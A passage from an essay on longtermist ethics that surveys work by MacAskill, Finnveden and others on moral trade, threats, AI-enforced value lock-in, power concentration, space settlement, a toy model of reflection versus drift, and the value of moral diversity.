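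Trade works less well when groups want to use the same resources in incompatible ways. Two groups that each want to fill every galaxy with worshippers of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. This matters because superintelligent advice and great wealth might leave more people wanting as many galaxies as they can get. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a hundred were altruistic, altruists would make up about a tenth of the people who want this.

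In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments in this essay, including those about trade.

Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he may think the world would have been better without her. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats like this. If each unit used this way does as much harm as a unit put to its best use does good, the future loses only two percentage points of its value (99 − 1 = 98). If it does a hundred times as much harm, the total falls below zero (99 − 100 = −1). MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats closely, and there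 is little public research because writing about threats might encourage people to make them. They also doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

Other obstacles could prevent an excellent future whether people rely on convergence or trade:

- Humanity could become extinct.
- Competition between groups could shape the future in ways that nobody chose, even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view.
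- False ideas could spread more easily than true ones, and some might be almost impossible to give up once a person had considered them.
- Early decisions could bind later people before they had worked out what they wanted.

Trade also requires that power isn't too concentrated. If a handful of people control everything, there is less chance that any of them holds the right view, and people outside the group who do hold it may have nothing to bargain with. But under majority rule, a majority could ban something a minority values highly, even though the majority barely cares about it.

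The result of a bargain also depends on when people make it. A woman who now wants a comfortable home and a long, healthy life might gladly give up her claim to distant galaxies in return. Once she has both, she may be left with wants that no amount of resources would satisfy, and she will drive a harder bargain. People also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this could make people more willing to commit now to a widely accepted way of reflecting than they would be after seeing where it led.

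## Which values last if change stops early or late

Later generations could correct the moral mistakes of earlier ones because values never stopped changing. If AI makes it possible to lock values in, whatever values are in force at that point may last. Someone who expects reflection to improve people's values would want lock-in to come late, while someone who thinks values only drift might want it to come soon.

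William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events within the lifetimes of people alive today could settle much about how valuable the future will be. He estimates that the variance in the future's possible value will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### An AI that guards a constitution

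In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how values could stop changing. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Suppose a government with AGI and no serious military rival wants to keep its constitution for ever.

Written rules leave gaps, and their authors may not be alive to fill them. Courts can't ask James Madison, for example, what he would have thought of face-recognition cameras. But the founders of a new government could discuss thousands of hard cases with an AI system until it understood what they meant, and later officials could consult that system when new cases came up.

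They would also have to protect it from damage. Suppose engineers keep copies in different places, each copy has a 1% chance of damage in any year, and once a year the engineers restore them all to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2 billion. (This assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a world war.)

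Even if a governing system's values are stored perfectly, they may change as it learns, and it has to keep learning to govern. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original system for each important decision. Several copies would hear the facts in different orders, discuss them and vote. If the order changed their verdicts, as it did for Ines and Rosa, officials would know that something besides the constitution had influenced the result. As an extreme precaution, officials could keep the systems away from any argument that destabilized them, even if this ended philosophical inquiry.

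This puts lock-in in conflict with reflection. Finnveden and colleagues allow that governments that kept doing philosophy might all come to behave in much the same way, for instance if moral realism is true. In that case, a government could preserve whatever values it chose only by refusing to reflect.

The plan also depends on getting AI systems to adopt the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government could probably manage it with enough time, since it would need only human-level systems and could ban competing ones. They are fairly confident that a society could then stay stable for millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible and leave open whether anyone would want to do it.

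### Death, rivals and distant stars

A government would find it easier to keep its values if nobody with different ones ever replaced its leaders. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had copied his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A less extreme way to end cohort replacement would be to design the next generation. Most new minds will probably be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and parents might one day choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who designed his citizens to approve of him wouldn't need informers, but a democracy could become just as static if every parent gave their children the accepted morality of the day.

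Competition between countries has also kept values changing. Power is still fairly widely spread today. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. MacAskill expects AI to let one country or alliance pull far ahead of the rest, because a small lead would grow quickly. Power could also become concentrated within a country that still holds elections. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours a future in which voters choose whoever offers them the most money, while a few oligarchs make the important decisions and influence what everyone else believes.

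Settling space could make the resulting balance of power permanent. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The most powerful groups would get nearly everything if star systems went to whoever reached them first, and the richest groups would if governments auctioned them. *The most important thing we'll ever do* adds that settlers could copy today's moral errors throughout the universe, and that huge numbers of digital minds would have to live with them.

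One country might also keep the others from leaving Earth. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, October 2026), Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse estimate that satellites able to shoot down rivals' rockets at launch would cost about $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, which the United States could afford. But rivals could launch more rockets than the satellites could hit, attack the satellites, or threaten war. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse put the chance that such a lock-out would let one country dominate all others at about 5%, and think a large but recoverable lead is far more likely.

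### Every earlier attempt failed

Anyone who predicts that some values will become permanent has to explain why nobody has made values permanent before. Hitler claimed his Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted twelve. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everybody to attend Catholic Mass, and within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass.

MacAskill replies with the analogy of a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows only that a long period of change can end. Finnveden and colleagues give a better reply by asking what ended earlier regimes and whether the same causes would still threaten a government with AGI.

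| Past cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Germany's defeat in 1945 | A world government |
| The death of leaders | New policies under the successors of Soviet and Chinese leaders | Longer lives, or AI officials |
| New technology | The printing press, which helped Protestantism spread | Running out of major inventions |
| Revolt | Soldiers who join a coup | An army of loyal AI systems |

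Removing only one of these causes wouldn't achieve much, because a ruler who never aged could still lose a war. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. So the record of failure is good evidence against any plan that relies on a single remedy, but much weaker evidence against a government that has all four, since no government has ever had them all.

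Nobody can test whether a government would last a million years, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but he called lock-in a weak point of that argument in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021).

A government could secure power for a million years in stages, without planning for the whole period at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Their chance of keeping power depends on how the risk of losing it changes from one stage to the next. If the risk is 10% at every stage, they are certain to lose power eventually, though they have about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or just over 10,000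 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

People who try to make their values permanent can also destroy other people's values without preserving their own. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Catharism did not return when the Church later lost much of its power over France.

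### A toy model of waiting

A toy model can show when it is better for change to stop. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any measurement. Suppose that there is a gap between a person's present values and her considered values, the ones she would hold after reflecting for as long as it was useful. If reflection closes 2% of the remaining gap each year, then after T years:

share of the gap left = e^(−0.02T)

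That leaves 82% of the gap after 10 years and 14% after 100. If AI made reflection ten times as fast, only 14% would be left after 10 years.

Suppose instead that values only drift, moving up or down at random with a yearly spread of 1. The total spread grows with the square root of time, to about 3 after 10 years and 10 after 100, but waiting longer does not, on average, move values in any particular direction.

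Suppose a society rates how much a digital mind's suffering should count, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as a person's). Its present answer is 10, and its considered answer would be 60. The table shows the answer the society would keep if change stopped at various times. For drift, the table shows the range in which the answer would fall about two-thirds of the time.

| When change stops | Reflection | Reflection ten times as fast | Drift only |
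|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 10 years | 19 | 53 | 7 to 13 |
| After 100 years | 53 | 60 | 0 to 20 |

If reflection is changing values, stopping now would be a disaster for digital minds, and each decade of waiting would improve the answer. If values only drift, someone who thinks 10 is about right has good reason to stop now, before later generations move away from it. But someone who thinks 10 is far too low might still prefer to wait, because drift is as likely to raise the number as to lower it. Drift is therefore a reason to stop early only for people who are satisfied with present values, and they have less reason to be satisfied if those values are themselves the product of earlier drift.

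Reflection could also lower the number, perhaps to 0 if digital minds turned out to feel nothing. Waiting would then keep people from making sacrifices for machines that can't benefit.

Real values probably change through both reflection and drift. In the model, reflection would then move values towards the considered answer while drift kept pushing them off course, and their typical distance from that answer would settle at about 5 points. Waiting would help a society that started more than 5 points away and harm one that started closer. The society in the example is 50 points away, so it should wait, but a real society wouldn't know its distance. If AI made both reflection and drift ten times faster, values would settle at the same distance in a tenth of the time. They would end up closer to the considered answer only if AI sped up reflection more than drift.

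People may not get to choose when change stops, either. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody locks values in. If reflection closes 2% of the remaining gap each year, an average of one-third of the original gap would be left at lock-in (0.01 ÷ 0.03). Reflection ten times as fast would cut this to about 5%, but if AI also made lock-in ten times as likely, the average would return to a third.

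The model leaves out the digital minds that would suffer during the wait. But people can delay a permanent decision and still act, since a parliament could protect those minds now through an ordinary law that its successors could repeal. The model also assumes that each person has one set of considered values, which Carlsmith gives reason to doubt, and that this set is the same for everyone. If considered values differ between people, Ines could be at 80 and Rosa at 20 after a century of reflection, and the future would depend on which of them was in charge.

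### Whose values would remain

An early lock-in would favour those who held power at the time. MacAskill thinks people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him, so he might reflect less than an ordinary citizen.

Rulers could lock in values even if they cared little about ideology. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AI sped up wars and political upheavals as much as everything else, people would live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to survive might have to make society far more stable than it is now, and making it permanently stable might then take little extra effort. Leaders with sincere beliefs would have a further motive, since leaving the future open would risk a later takeover by their ideological opponents, whether fascists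 replacing a liberal government or liberals replacing a fascist one.

People who reflect carefully are at a disadvantage because they commit more slowly. A ruler who is sure of his religion can try to make it permanent on his first day in office, while one who wants to think for fifty years must first keep the peace for that long. Finnveden and colleagues describe how people could begin by making society stable in other ways, leave the question of values open, and settle it gradually over hundreds of years as they became more confident. But making society stable first is also how a regime reaches lock-in escape velocity. An emergency government that promises to step down once the reflection is over would have the same powers as one that never intends to.

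If there were no lock-in and groups kept competing, the values that spread best would have the advantage. On Earth, these might be the values of religious groups with many children, as Hanson expects. In space, they might be those of groups that value expanding as fast as possible for its own sake. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* notes that the distances would make it far harder for a central government to keep order in space.

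Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could weaken selection for values that help their holders win. A human army fights better if its soldiers believe in the cause. If AI systems pursue any goal equally well, a community of monks could defend itself as competently as a community of conquerors, but the monks would still fall behind if they chose not to expand. Waiting therefore helps the most reflective people only if something restrains the competition while they think.

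### Keeping a variety of values

If nobody can tell in advance whose values are best, it may be safer to keep many kinds. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, reports an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that societies benefit when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these will be mistaken, but a few may be advances. Benjamin Lay's attack on slavery seemed eccentric to most of his neighbours, and if society had locked in only the majority's view in 1737, his would have been lost.

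*The value of moral diversity* (Forethought, April 2026) uses simple models to estimate how many people should share control of the future if the only aim is for it to go as well as possible. The estimate is between about 10,000 and a million, provided they differ as much as randomly chosen people do.

In the main model, most people want a pleasant life nearby and care little about distant galaxies. Those galaxies go to two rare groups: "bodhisattvas", who have the right values and are determined to act on them, and "rivals", who want the same resources for something else. The future's value is the fraction of people in these two groups who are bodhisattvas. If each group makes up one person in 10,000, this fraction averages a half whenever the powerholders include anyone from either group. If there are only a few powerholders, they usually include no one from either group.

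The second column of this table shows the average value of the future under these assumptions. The third also assumes that one person in a million is a "destroyer", and that any one destroyer would ruin everything.

| People sharing power | Without destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
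| 10 million | 50% | Almost 0% |

The best number depends heavily on how common bodhisattvas are, and Forethought's guesses range from one person in four to one in a million. Forethought also considers it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much. The models leave out fairness, a strong reason for billions of people to have a say. Forethought's best guess is that the ideal amount of diversity is greater than the models imply.

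The case against rule by a handful of people is much stronger. A group that seized power would probably consist of colleagues or political allies, so ten of them would bring less variety than ten strangers. Forethought thinks that even 10 to 100 powerholders with different outlooks would improve reflection considerably, because they could contradict one another as equals. Rare views would also be more likely to be heard. One powerholder in a larger group might be a "superreflector", who would have AI systems build the strongest case for every known set of values and search millions of new ones for insights the others had missed.

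A variety of values protects against mistakes only while people keep listening to each other. If 10,000 powerholders each used technology to make their own beliefs unshakeable, their values would still vary, but nobody would learn from anyone else. They would also need a way to stop anyone intent on destruction, so at least one rule would have to apply to all of them.

### Drift worth preventing

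Some changes in values, such as a return to slavery like the one under Napoleon, would do so much damage that it may be better to rule them out. Few people today expect further reflection to show that slavery is acceptable, so a permanent ban would carry little risk and could prevent something terrible. The case for a ban is stronger still for weapons that could end civilisation, since a single lapse might leave nobody alive to correct it. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to stop people from locking in bad values later.

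They suggest that institutions could resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A good argument could then change the basic laws, but bribery, a coup or a slow change of fashion could not. It is difficult to write down what counts as a good argument. The test of hearing the facts in different orders would catch some accidental changes, but not a mistaken argument that persuaded everyone in any order. A simpler safeguard is to give each rule an expiry date. The AI-enforced treaties that MacAskill describes could lapse after thirty years, for example, which would at least force people to reconsider them.

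Widespread certainty is not enough reason to make a value permanent, because people have been sure of terrible things. For centuries, most European lawmakers would have gladly banned sex between men forever. Such a ban would have been especially hard to correct, because anyone who spoke against it risked incriminating himself. A ban on slavery doesn't deter objections in this way, since people who think slavery is justified can say so without being enslaved. If permanent laws should leave people able to correct mistakes, a law against training AI systems to deny that they suffer would be a reasonable candidate, because it would protect evidence that later generations might need to find out that they were wrong.
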